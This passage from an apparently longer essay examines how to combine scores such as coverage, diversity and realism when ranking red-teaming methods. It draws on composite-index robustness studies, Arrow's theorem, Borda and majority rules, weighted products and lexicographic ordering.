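Adjusting the weights to the new ranges doesn't fully solve the problem. If the team removes A and B but keeps all its exchange rates, the r* for C's lead over E falls from 0.66 to 0.31, even though the trade-off between C and E is the same. Values of r* are therefore comparable only between pairs scored on the same scales. It is better to publish the exchange rate at which two methods swap places, because it doesn't depend on the scales.

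### How stable are real indices?

Foster and colleagues counted the fully robust pairs in several well-known indices. The Environmental Performance Index (EPI) appears three times in the table below because its publishers group the same data into two, six or ten components. The last column gives the expected share if the components were independent, which is 2 × 2⁻ᵏ for k components.

| Index | Components | Options ranked | Fully robust pairs | Expected if independent |
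|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 177 | 69.8% | 25% |
| EPI, 2008 | 2 | 149 | 47.4% | 50% |
| EPI, 2008 | 6 | 149 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| EPI, 2008 | 10 | 149 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 10 | 157 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| Red-teaming methods A to H | 3 | 8 | 10.7% | 25% |

The HDI is far more stable than the others. Nearly 70% of its comparisons between countries hold under any weights, and 91.8% have an r* of at least 0.25. But most of those comparisons are between countries that are easy to rank. Among the ten countries with the highest scores in 2004, only four of the 45 pairs hold under any weights, and 21 have an r* of at least 0.25. Norway came first, ahead of Iceland, but Iceland would have led if health's weight had been above about 0.46.

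Comparisons between red-teaming methods are likely to resemble those within the top ten more than those across the full list, because the disputes are about how to order the good methods. Among the undominated methods C, E, F, G and H, none of the ten pairs keeps the same order under every set of weights.

#### Why correlation makes a ranking stable

The three versions of the EPI give every country the same overall score at the published weights, but the share of fully robust pairs falls from 47.4% to 1.5% as the number of components rises. Robustness falls when the new components disagree with each other, because each disagreement lets some weighting reverse the order of a pair. Adding components is not enough by itself to lower robustness, since Foster and colleagues show that copying a component several times and dividing its weight among the copies leaves every r* unchanged.

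With two components and no ties, the link is exact. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of all pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and:

Share of fully robust pairs = (tau + 1) ÷ 2

The two-component EPI has a tau of −0.053, which gives the 47.4% in the table. With more components, the formula gives the maximum share of fully robust pairs if tau is taken from the two components that agree least. For the 2004 HDI, those are health and education, with a tau of 0.55, so at most 78% of pairs could be fully robust. Among A to H, diversity and realism agree on the order of only nine of the 28 pairs. Their tau is −0.36, so at most 32% of pairs could be fully robust, whatever the coverage scores.

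An index with this kind of stability may be redundant. McGillivray made this criticism of the HDI in 1991, because its components are so closely correlated that any one of them ranks countries in much the same way as the whole index. The later paper, which McGillivray co-wrote, treats the same correlation as a strength and leaves the tension between the two views for further research.

Both views can be right. When the components of a score are highly correlated, errors in the weights change the ranking little, but the extra components also add little information. A stable ranking is therefore reassuring only if the criteria could have ranked the methods differently. For example, a red team could make its ranking much more stable by replacing diversity and realism with two more versions of the success rate, but it would then know less about its methods.

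### Which weightings should count?

A fully robust comparison has to hold even when one criterion gets all the weight, a weighting that hardly anyone who chose three criteria would want. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) propose that people first agree on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each criterion. A comparison is then robust if no weighting within those limits reverses it.

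If one option scores higher than another at every corner of the permitted region of weights, it scores higher throughout the region, because the difference between their weighted scores is linear in the weights. With three criteria whose weights sum to 1 and must each lie between 1/6 and 1/2, there are only six corners to check, which are the six ways of assigning the weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the criteria.

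The limits a team sets on the weights can change which method ranks first. In the full pool of eight, C ranks first under every weighting that gives each criterion at least a quarter of the weight. If the team lowers that minimum to a sixth and caps each weight at a half, C no longer always ranks first. With a third of the weight on coverage, a sixth on diversity and a half on realism, H scores 0.779 and C scores 0.726. Agreeing on limits is probably easier than agreeing on exact weights, but it still requires a judgment about what matters, so a team should set the limits, like the list of criteria, before seeing the scores.

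Seth and McGillivray used their test on changes in the HDI for 123 countries over six periods between 1980 and 2013. They let the weights on health and education vary from 0.1 to 0.7 and the weight on income from 0.05 to 0.9. For each country and period, they checked whether an improvement in the index held at all the corners of that region.

| Period | Countries whose HDI rose | Robust rises |
|---|---|---|
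| 1980–1985 | 111 | 78 |
| 1985–1990 | 106 | 80 |
| 1990–2000 | 110 | 100 |
| 2000–2005 | 117 | 106 |
| 2005–2010 | 121 | 106 |
| 2010–2013 | 113 | 99 |

Only 33 of the 123 countries improved robustly in all six periods. The number was 36 when Seth and McGillivray replaced the plain average with the geometric mean, which the UN adopted in 2010 and which penalises uneven results.

The figure of 33 understates how robust the individual rises were. Of the 678 rises, 569 (84%) were robust. A country is left out of the 33 if it fails in a single period, and it can fail because its index fell, which has nothing to do with the weights. The result is therefore better evidence against claims about a long series of changes than against claims about a single change. For example, "This method has improved with every release" is much more fragile than "the latest version is better than the one before",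 because every comparison between releases has to hold.

The exact limits on the weights made little difference here. In *Weighting and comparison robustness with composite indicators*, Seth, Foster and McGillivray (2021) let all three weights range from 0.1 to 0.75 and found robust improvements in 36 countries throughout, or in 38 with the geometric mean.

### When more than the weights can change

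Whoever builds an index chooses the indicators and the rule for combining them, as well as the weights. Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, varied all three together for two world university rankings, one from Shanghai's Jiao Tong University and one from the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES). They pooled the twelve indicators and recalculated the ranking of the 88 universities near the top of both lists in 130 scenarios.

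Harvard finished in the top five in every scenario, and Cambridge did so in 98% of them. Lower-placed universities' ranks varied more. The University of California, Santa Barbara, had a median rank of 62, but its ranks fell in ten bands of about five places each, with no more than 18% of the scenarios in any band. Saisana and D'Hombres concluded that the spread was too wide for any rank to be meaningful for about 50 of the 88 universities. They recommend giving each university a range of ranks instead of a single number.

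Saisana, d'Hombres and Saltelli (2011), in *Rickety numbers*, extended the analysis to the full tables. For each university, they calculated an interval containing 99% of its simulated ranks. The published rank lay outside that interval for 54 of the 503 universities in the Shanghai table and 250 of the 400 in the THES table. They found that conclusions about single universities and countries were unsound, but that conclusions about large regions, such as Europe compared with the United States, were more reliable.

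These studies don't isolate the effect of weights, because many other choices changed at the same time. The share of scenarios in which a university reaches the top ten is also not the probability that it belongs there, since the researchers chose the scenarios. But a published ranking depends on all these choices, so a test that varies only the weights will usually make it look more robust than it is.

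The leader stays first when the weights change if it is well ahead on most indicators, as Harvard was, but it can lose first place if several options are close, as Norway and Iceland were.

### Stated weight and actual influence

A criterion with 20% of the weight can have much more or less than 20% of the influence on the result, though readers tend to assume the two match. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) show this in *Ratings and rankings* with a hypothetical university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. They measure each criterion's influence by the squared correlation, from 0 to 1, between that criterion and the total score.

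Suppose the three criteria are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 across staff while teaching and administration each have a variance of 1. The influence of publications is then 0.78, and that of teaching and administration is 0.02 each, so teaching well barely raises a person's score.

The dean can remove that problem by rescaling all three criteria to the same variance. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, they reinforce each other, and each has an influence of 0.66 while publications have only 0.23. A researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching, despite the equal weights.

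For real indices, Paruolo and colleagues use a more general version of this measure, which also works when the relationship is curved. It is the average share of the variation in the index that would disappear if one component were held fixed. They applied it to the 2009 HDI, using the 142 countries with complete data:

| Component | Stated weight | Variation removed by fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
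| GDP per person | 33% | 84% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |

Enrolment has a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The last column adds up to far more than 100% because the components are correlated, so fixing one also narrows the likely values of the others. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such a case "little more than cosmetic", which is consistent with the high share of fully robust pairs in the 2004 index.

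When components conflict, the mismatch between weight and influence can be larger. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, two sevenths each. Holding "sustainable use of resources" constant would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the index, while holding "sustainable world" constant would have removed less than a tenth, because some of the components are negatively correlated. In the THES university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had 20% of the weight but only 9% of the influence, when the influences are rescaled to add up to 100%.

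Paruolo and colleagues also asked whether different weights could have given each component its stated importance. For four of the five indices they tried, this was impossible without making some weights negative. Publishers could not use a negative weight, because it would lower a country's score for doing better on that component.

The same calculation for A to H, at equal weights in the full pool, gives squared correlations of 0.39 for coverage, 0.29 for diversity and 0.13 for realism. Eight related methods are too few for precise figures, but realism clearly has the least influence despite having a third of the weight. Without A and B, the correlation between realism and the total score is slightly negative across the remaining six methods.

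The measure is useful for checking what a publisher tells its readers. A red team that announces "realism counts for a third of our score" invites readers to think that realistic methods do well in the ranking, and it should check whether they do. Finding that one criterion has little influence doesn't prove that the weights are wrong, because the team can have good reasons for choosing them.

### Are equal weights a fair default?

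Most composite indices weight their components equally because nobody can justify other weights. Ravallion objects to the whole practice in *Mashup indices of development*. He calls an index a "mashup" when existing theory and practice give little or no guidance on how to design it, which leaves its producer free to set an unusually large number of its parts. A red-teaming score made from coverage, diversity and realism fits that description well.

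In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, Ravallion criticises a UN poverty index that combines several kinds of deprivation. Economists can add up a household's consumption using market prices as weights, which economic theory supports under certain conditions. A poverty index with several dimensions adds "apples and oranges" with no known relative price. Topics and harm categories in red teaming have no market prices either.

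He also complained in 2011 that the HDI's three weights had not changed in twenty years, and doubted that its designers had got them right the first time. Another economist, Allen Kelley, argued in 1991 that income deserved a higher weight because it gives people the means to choose among other goods. But Kelley accepted that any weights would be hard to justify, and asked for tests of how much the results depended on them.

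Seth and McGillivray consider equal weights broadly defensible when there is no scientific guidance, provided that the publisher warns readers how far the ranking depends on the weights. They note that economists routinely report measures of uncertainty next to their statistical estimates, while composite indices usually appear without any.

The defence of equal weights is reasonable for an index whose scales are fixed and whose components people have discussed for decades. It is weaker for red-teaming scores, whose scales depend on the pool. Equal weights make a harm category worth 29 topics when A and B are in the pool and 177 when they are not. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, ask that weights be open to public scrutiny, account for the trade-offs they create and respect the preferences of the people concerned. Equal weights easily meet the first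 requirement, but they meet the other two only by chance.

A useful warning would therefore state the scales as well as the weights. For A to H, it could state that C ranks first at equal weights on the scales of the full pool. If the other two weights stay equal to each other, H overtakes C when the weight on realism passes 0.52, F does when the weight on diversity passes 0.67, and E does when the weight on coverage passes 0.78. Leaving A and B out of the scales lowers E's threshold to 0.36.

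## Does Arrow's theorem rule out a fair ranking?

A team that cannot defend any weights might ignore the sizes of the differences and use only the order of the methods on each criterion. This treats each criterion as a voter and each method as a candidate, so the team needs a fair way to combine the rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet five conditions that each look reasonable.

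The most familiar way of counting is majority rule, which puts X above Y if X is ahead on more criteria than Y. The rule is easiest to follow when there are few ties. Coverage has many, so the average success rate stands in for it here. The eight variants then have these orders:

| Criterion | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Success rate | D, E, G, F, H, C, A, B |
| Diversity | F, C, E, B, A, D, G, H |
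| Realism | H, G, C, B, A, E, F, D |

### A majority cycle in the table

E beats G on success rate and diversity. G beats C on success rate and realism. C beats E on diversity and realism. Majority rule therefore puts E above G, G above C and C above E, which is not a ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

Ten of the 56 trios among the eight methods form a cycle. Three random orders produce a cycle among any three methods with probability 1/18, so chance alone would produce about three cycles. The higher count is consistent with the conflict between the goals, though some of the leads are small. G is ahead of C by only 0.014 in realism, and if a team treated that gap as a tie, G would no longer beat C.

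When the comparisons form a cycle, their order can decide the result. Suppose a lab tests each new method against its current favourite and keeps whichever wins on more criteria. If the methods arrive in the order B, C, E, F, H, G, D, A, the lab ends up with A, which C dominates. If they arrive in the order B, A, D, C, F, G, H, E, it ends up with E.

A common remedy is to publish a shortlist, the smallest group of methods that each beat every method outside the group. Here the shortlist contains all eight methods. E loses only to C, but C loses to G, G loses to D, and D loses to both A and B. The shortlist therefore includes A and B, even though C beats them on every criterion.

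Majority rule also doesn't account for the size of each lead. E beats F because it leads by 2.4 points in success rate and 0.005 in realism, although F has 130 more topics. A beats D because it leads in diversity and realism, although D succeeds more than twice as often.

Replacing success rate with coverage removes the cycle between E, G and C, because G and C cover the same number of categories. C is then unbeaten, with wins over A, B, D and E and ties with F, G and H. But the methods still can't be completely ranked, because A beats D, D beats G and G beats A.

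### The five conditions

Bouyssou and colleagues set out Arrow's conditions for voters and candidates. For criteria and methods, they are:

1. *Universality*: the rule accepts every possible combination of orders.
2. *Transitivity*: the result is always a complete ranking, possibly with ties. If X is above Y and Y is above Z, then X is above Z.
3. *Unanimity*: if X is ahead of Y on every criterion, X is above Y in the result.
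4. *Independence*: the final order of X and Y depends only on which of the two is ahead on each criterion.
5. *Non-dictatorship*: no single criterion settles the order of every pair regardless of the others.

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more methods and a finite number of criteria, no rule meets all five conditions.

Independence is the most demanding of the five conditions. It stops a rule from considering how far one method leads another, or from using a third method to decide between two others. The second restriction is attractive for red-teaming because adding a weak baseline cannot change the order of C and E.

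### Why the conditions clash

The proof has two parts. The first shows that if a group of criteria can determine the order of one pair of methods when all the other criteria favor the opposite order, it can determine the order of every pair.

Suppose a group of criteria is enough to rank method X above method Y even when Y is ahead on every other criterion. Now suppose a third method, Z, is scored so that the order is X, Y, Z on every criterion in the group, and Y is ahead of both X and Z on all the others. The final ranking has X above Y by assumption and Y above Z by unanimity, so X is above Z by transitivity. This holds for either order of X and Z on the other criteria. By independence, the final ranking therefore has X above Z whenever X is ahead of Z on every criterion in the group. Repeating the argument with other methods extends this to every pair. Social choice theorists call such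 a group decisive.

The second part shows that the smallest decisive group has only one member. All the criteria together are decisive, by unanimity. Suppose that the smallest decisive group is success rate and diversity together. The scores of E, G and C then lead to a contradiction:

- E is ahead of G on both success rate and diversity, so the final ranking has E above G.
- C is ahead of G only on diversity. If the final ranking had C above G, diversity would have settled that pair alone and would be decisive without success rate. Success rate and diversity would then not be the smallest decisive group, so G must be at least as high as C.
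- E is therefore above C. But E is ahead of C only on success rate, so success rate is decisive alone, which again contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any decisive group of two or more criteria, so the smallest decisive group is a single criterion, which is a dictator.

Every rule that uses only the order of methods on each criterion has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority rule gives up transitivity because it can produce cycles. Dominance avoids cycles but gives up completeness because it leaves most pairs unordered. Strict priority gives up non-dictatorship because one criterion takes precedence over all the others, but it meets the other four conditions.

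### Borda counts and win rates

The Borda count, which dates from 1781, violates independence. It adds up a method's places on all the criteria, and the lowest total wins. Many AI benchmarks use the win rate, which is the share of all pairwise comparisons that a model wins, and this gives the same ranking as the Borda count.

| Method | Sum of places, all eight methods | Sum of places without A and B |
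|---|---|---|
| E | 11 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 11 |
| F | 12 | 10 |
| G | 12 | 10 |
| H | 14 | 12 |
| D | 15 | 11 |
| B | 16 | – |
| A | 17 | – |

C and E tie for first place when A and B are in the pool. Without A and B, E leads alone and C drops to joint fourth. A and B both lie between C and E on realism, so each adds a place to C's lead over E on that measure. If coverage replaces success rate, C leads E by one place in the full pool and trails by one place without A and B. Min-max scaling produced the same reversal for a different reason, so a team that switches from weighted scores to places still has the problem.

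The Borda count also treats every step between adjacent places as equal. On diversity, E ranks one place above B by 0.6 topics, and C ranks one place above E by 105. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, offers a defence of this for cases where people know only the order. Any one step is then as likely as any other to be the larger, so counting them equally is a reasonable guess. But a red team has the actual scores, so it doesn't need to guess.

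In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often such reversals happen among 30 systems on GLUE, a language benchmark. They started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the first two changed. Over 50 runs, the order changed an average of about eight times per run under the Borda count and 2.8 times under the Copeland rule, which ranks each system by its majority wins minus its majority losses. It never changed under the plain average of the scores, because a system's average doesn't depend on the other systems.

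#### Disagreement and instability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and apply Arrow's theorem to them. Their example has three models and nine tasks:

| Number of tasks | Order of the three models | Order after a fourth model joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
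| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

At first, models 1 and 2 each win ten comparisons, and model 3 wins seven. The fourth model leaves the order of the first three unchanged on every task, but it loses to model 2 on all nine tasks and to model 1 on only six. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so the tie is broken. (The paper gives model 1 17 wins, which is a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

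Zhang and Hardt then measured this instability in 11 benchmarks that rank models by win rate. In each, they took the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for additions that would change the order most. In more than half of the benchmarks, these additions moved at least one model by half the length of the ranking or more. Benchmarks where the order of the models varied more from task to task tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.50 or 0.61 depending on the measure of change.

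These are close to worst cases, because Zhang and Hardt chose the additions for their effect. They also had to fill in missing scores, which may have distorted the correlation. But the pattern makes sense, because if two models come in the same order on every task, adding a third can't reverse it. Red teams score coverage, diversity and realism separately because the three often produce different rankings, so a win rate based on them is likely to be unstable too.

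### How often do real criteria produce cycles?

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for both problems in a benchmark that tests language models on 57 school and university subjects. The voters were metrics of accuracy, running time and output length. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects. When they ranked the models by average place, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects.

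In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus down to fifth, behind Qwen 1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5.

Cycles exist in most subjects, but these counts don't measure how often a comparison contains one. Gordienko and colleagues measured this by combining each of 83 sets of models with each of 42 sets of metrics in every subject, which gave 198,702 cases. Majority rule produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random orders.

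Much of that consistency comes from metrics that measure almost the same thing. Four of the six metrics are versions of accuracy that differ in how strictly an answer has to match.

| Three metrics used | Consistent majority rankings |
|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 100.00% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 80.84% |

The figure of 99.94% is less reassuring than it looks, because two accuracy metrics that nearly always agree will outvote the efficiency metric, making accuracy nearly a dictator. A red team that used coverage, success rate and realism would get a similar result. In the table of A to H, whenever two methods differ in coverage, the one with higher coverage also has the higher success rate, so realism could never change their order.

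Coverage, diversity and realism each measure something different, so they are more like one accuracy metric with two efficiency metrics. That makes the 80.84% figure the closest comparison, though it comes from other criteria and mostly from small sets of models.

A consistent ranking can also change depending on which questions are sampled. Gordienko and colleagues took 3,825 cases in which accuracy, time and length gave a consistent ranking and recalculated all three on random samples of the questions. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

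### Orders that cannot form a cycle

Arrow's first condition requires a rule to work for every combination of orders, but real criteria may never produce some of those combinations. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority rule never produces a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when the orders are single-peaked. Orders are single-peaked if the candidates can be lined up so that each voter likes them less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. Voters who judge parties by their position from left to right are the standard example.

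Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three metrics, each with a different winner:

- Accuracy: GPT-4 Preview, GPT-4, GPT-3.5
- Time: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4 Preview
- Length: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Preview

All three metrics are single-peaked when the models are arranged in the order GPT-4 Preview, GPT-4, GPT-3.5. Majority rule then ranks GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4 Preview third.

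This works because, of any three candidates on the line, no voter ranks the middle one last. When three voters produce a cycle among three candidates, each candidate is last once. In the cycle between E, G and C, C is last on success rate, G on diversity and E on realism, so none of them can go in the middle of the line. If the orders are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority rule gives a consistent ranking.

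Variants C to H come close to this pattern on coverage, diversity and realism when ordered H, G, C, F, E, D. Diversity rises as far as F and then falls. Coverage is level from H to F and higher at E and D. Realism falls throughout, except that E is 0.005 above F. Success rate fits much less well because it is lower at C than on either side.

#### A procedure for checking

Gordienko and colleagues suggest testing the orders before choosing a rule:

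1. Check whether the orders are single-peaked or meet one of two similar conditions. One is that every set of three or more models contains a group that all the metrics put entirely above or entirely below the rest. The other is that no two metrics disagree on more than one pair.
2. If none of these conditions holds, apply majority rule anyway and see whether the result is consistent.
3. If it is not, look for a single method that beats every other.
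4. If there is none, publish the shortlist of methods that all beat everything outside it, and show the conflicts within it.

They tried this on 80 data sets from OpenML, a public collection. Only four met one of the conditions in the first step, but 40 had a consistent majority ranking. Another 21 had a method that beat all the others. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a shortlist that left out at least one method, and one did not. The table of A to H resembles that last data set when the methods are compared on success rate, diversity and realism.

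If a team needs one winner from the shortlist, Gordienko and colleagues suggest picking the method that scores best on the most important criterion. This can be a poor choice when the shortlist is long. For example, if success rate matters most, the team would pick D, which loses to five of the other seven methods by majority rule.

### Do numerical scores avoid the problem?

Red-teaming scores are numbers, so a team doesn't have to reduce them to rankings. Zhang and Hardt correctly note that Arrow's theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average numerical scores. But Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with numerical scores if each criterion's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do.

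The reason, Roberts explains, is that the size of a gap on such a scale means something only in comparison with another gap on the same scale. F's lead of 25 topics over C, for example, is small next to C's lead of 105 over E. But independence rules out using E to decide between F and C, so we know only that F is ahead. Min-max scaling avoids this problem by comparing each gap with the range of the pool, which violates independence.

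To escape the theorem without breaking independence, a team needs to be able to compare more than gaps on one criterion. The rules that remain depend on what it can compare:

| What the team can compare | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Only the order on each criterion | Dictatorship |
| Gaps on one criterion, but not across criteria | Dictatorship |
| Gaps across criteria | Weighted sums |
| Levels across criteria, but not gaps | Ranking by one score, such as each method's worst |
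| Ratios on one criterion, with all scores above zero | Products |

A team can compare gaps across criteria if it has a rule for how much gain on one criterion offsets a given loss on another. It can compare levels if it grades every criterion on a common scale, so that "poor" coverage is as bad as "poor" realism. It could then rank each method by its lowest grade.

To use a weighted sum, a team must know more than which of two gaps matters more. Suppose it judges that E's lead over C in coverage matters more than C's lead over E in either diversity or realism. C's two leads together may still outweigh E's. Roberts proves that if a rule can use only the order of the gaps between the two options being compared, it must add up just two criteria with equal weight and ignore the rest.

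### Multiplying the scores

Coverage, diversity and realism all have a natural zero, so the ratio of two methods' scores is meaningful regardless of which other methods are in the pool. F has 8% more topics than C, and C is 16% more realistic than F. These percentages have no units, so they can be compared across criteria.

The rule that fits such scales is a product in which each score may have its own exponent:

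Score = coverageᵃ × diversityᵇ × realismᶜ

If someone multiplies every method's diversity by 10, all the weighted products rise by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. With a weighted sum, the ranking can change unless the weights are adjusted too. In 1997 the economists Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark showed that, for positive scores with a separate unit on each criterion, a continuous complete ranking that respects unanimity must use a weighted product. Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch later drew a similar conclusion for environmental indices.

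With all three exponents equal to 1 and coverage written as a share, the results are:

| Method | C | F | E | H | G | D | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 139.5 | 129.7 | 88.5 | 80.4 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 59.9 | 51.7 |

This order stays the same whichever methods a team adds or removes. It would also have stayed the same if Hu and colleagues had measured realism with another sample of real prompts and the same language model, because every method's realism would have changed by the same factor.

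Multiplying the scores also suits a developer who values extra topics more when the tests are realistic, because each extra topic then raises the combined score in proportion to the realism score.

But the exponents still need to be justified. Setting them all to 1 means that 1% more coverage is worth as much as 1% more topics or 1% more realism, and nothing in the theorem supports that choice. C and F have equal coverage, so their order depends only on the other two exponents. F overtakes C if the diversity exponent is about twice the realism exponent. E overtakes C only if the coverage exponent is about seven times each of the others.

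The exchange rate also varies by method. One point of coverage is worth 3.7 topics at C's scores and 2.0 at D's. A weighted sum is a better fit for a team that has a fixed rate in mind.

Multiplying scores also causes problems when one of them is zero. A method that succeeds on 9% of its tests in each of the 14 categories has zero coverage under the 10% threshold, so its product is zero however diverse and realistic its tests are. Min-max scores are unsuitable for multiplying for the same reason, since the worst method on each measure gets a zero. In the full pool, B is worst on coverage, H on diversity and D on realism, so all three would have a product of zero.

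### Are criteria really voters?

Engineers have argued since the 1990s about whether Arrow's theorem applies to choosing between designs on several criteria. Some say it does not, because criteria are not people. There is no agreed way to compare the strength of two voters' preferences, but a designer can often decide how much heavier a part can be in exchange for more strength. Others reply that the theorem is about combining rankings, whether they come from people or measurements. In their view, methods based on trade-offs avoid the theorem only by assuming that the designer already has overall preferences, so such methods cannot be used to derive those preferences from the criteria.

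Bouyssou and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that the theorem forces an analyst to compromise between its conditions but does not doom multi-criteria decision analysis. They also note that, unlike in an election, a decision maker can often compare some options overall without any rule, for example by judging that X and Y are both better than Z while hesitating between X and Y. An analyst can use the clear judgments to set the exchange rates, then apply those rates to the unclear pair.

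The disagreement is partly about what information the designer has. A red team that knows its exchange rates between criteria can use a weighted sum, which the theorem doesn't rule out. If it has no rates and uses only the order on each criterion, the theorem applies, whether or not the criteria are called voters. A team that doesn't know its rates yet is better off trying to estimate them than looking for a perfect voting rule.

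When several people have different exchange rates, they become the voters, and Arrow's theorem applies in its original setting. Majority counts can then hide their disagreement. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues describe a population in which 60% of users rank six language models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In a second population, users have ten different orders, but the vote shares for every pair of models are the same as in the first. A leaderboard built from those votes puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top in both cases. These three include the favourite of everyone in the second population, but they are the three models that 40% of the first population like least. If regulators and engineers rank red-teaming methods in opposite orders, publishing each group's ranking would show a conflict that the combined vote hides.

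## Can one objective be placed strictly above the others?

A team that has no exchange rates may still be sure which criterion matters most. It can then rank the methods by strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, in the way a dictionary turns to the second letter of two words only when the first letters match. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, gives a definition that works for any number of criteria. In plain words:

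X ranks above Y if X is better on the first criterion on which they differ

The rule gives four different rankings of the eight variants, depending on the order of coverage, diversity and realism. When diversity or realism comes first, the order of the other two doesn't matter, because no two variants tie on the first objective.

| First criterion | Second criterion | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
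| Coverage | Diversity | E, D, F, C, G, H, A, B |
| Coverage | Realism | E, D, H, G, C, F, A, B |
| Diversity | Either | F, C, E, B, A, D, G, H |
| Realism | Either | H, G, C, B, A, E, F, D |

C leads the full pool at equal weights but never wins under strict priority. The winner must have the highest score on the first criterion, alone or tied, and C doesn't have the highest score on any criterion.

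The rule has some good properties. E dominates D and ranks above it in every row, and removing A and B doesn't change the order of the others.

But under strict priority, no gain on a lower objective can make up for even a small loss on a higher one. Fishburn writes that for preferences of this type, the question "How much better?" is irrelevant. With diversity first, E ranks above B because it found 0.6 more topics per category. If B had found one more topic per category, it would have ranked above E, although B covers seven harm categories and E covers thirteen.

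Fishburn also reports a theorem closely related to Arrow's. If a team wants a complete ranking of every possible combination of scores, looks only at which method is ahead on each criterion, and recognises at least three levels on each criterion, then it can only use lexicographic rules.

### Why no ordinary score can express strict priority

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no rule giving each method a single ordinary number can reproduce a lexicographic order when the criteria are continuous. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short proof. It is restated here with success rate as the first criterion and only two levels of diversity, 100 and 200 topics:

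1. Suppose there were a score u that always gave the higher-ranked method the higher number. At any success rate a, the method with more topics ranks higher, so u(a, 200) > u(a, 100). These two numbers mark the ends of an interval.
2. At any higher success rate b, even the method with 100 topics ranks above every method at a, so u(b, 100) > u(a, 200). The interval for b therefore lies entirely above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
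3. Every interval contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Each success rate therefore has a fraction of its own.
4. It is possible to list all the fractions one after another, but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1. There are more possible success rates than fractions, so the score u cannot exist.

This problem doesn't arise with published results, because they have only a few decimal places. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* derives the conditions under which a weighted sum reproduces a lexicographic rule on criteria that take discrete values. To rank on coverage first and diversity second, for example, the sum could give 1,000 points for each harm category and one point for each topic. Diversity can't exceed 1,000 topics, so no lead in topics can make up for a missing category.

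A much lower rate is enough for the eight variants. F has 164.5 more topics than D but one fewer category, and this is the largest such gap. Any rate above 164.5 topics per category therefore ranks the eight in the same order as strict priority for coverage. The two rankings could differ only if a new method were added. For example, a method with twelve categories and 600 topics would beat E at a rate of 165 but lose to it under strict priority.

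Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, shows what strict priority would look like as a weight. In a number system that includes infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, this score works:

Score = first criterion + ε × second criterion

Here ε is an infinitesimal, so the second criterion only breaks ties. No finite amount of it can make up for even the smallest loss on the first. Few teams that say "coverage matters most" mean that they would give up any number of topics for one more category. Most probably mean that coverage deserves a high weight.

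### Fine and coarse measurement

The second criterion matters only when two methods tie on the first, and ties are less common when the team measures the first more finely. With coverage first, seven of the 28 pairs of methods tie and are compared on the second criterion. With diversity or realism first, no pairs tie, so the other two criteria don't affect the ranking.

When the first criterion is measured finely, noise can easily determine the winner. If success rate comes first, D beats E by 1.3 points, although E dominates D on the other three criteria. Each variant ran about 280,000 tests, so the gap probably isn't due to chance in which tests were drawn. But a second round of tuning might shift a success rate by more than a point.

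Suppose two methods' true rates differ by one point and each measured rate has a standard error of one point. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the worse method will appear better about 24% of the time. A mistake of this size has little effect on a weighted score because the other criteria still count, but under strict priority it determines the ranking regardless of the other scores.

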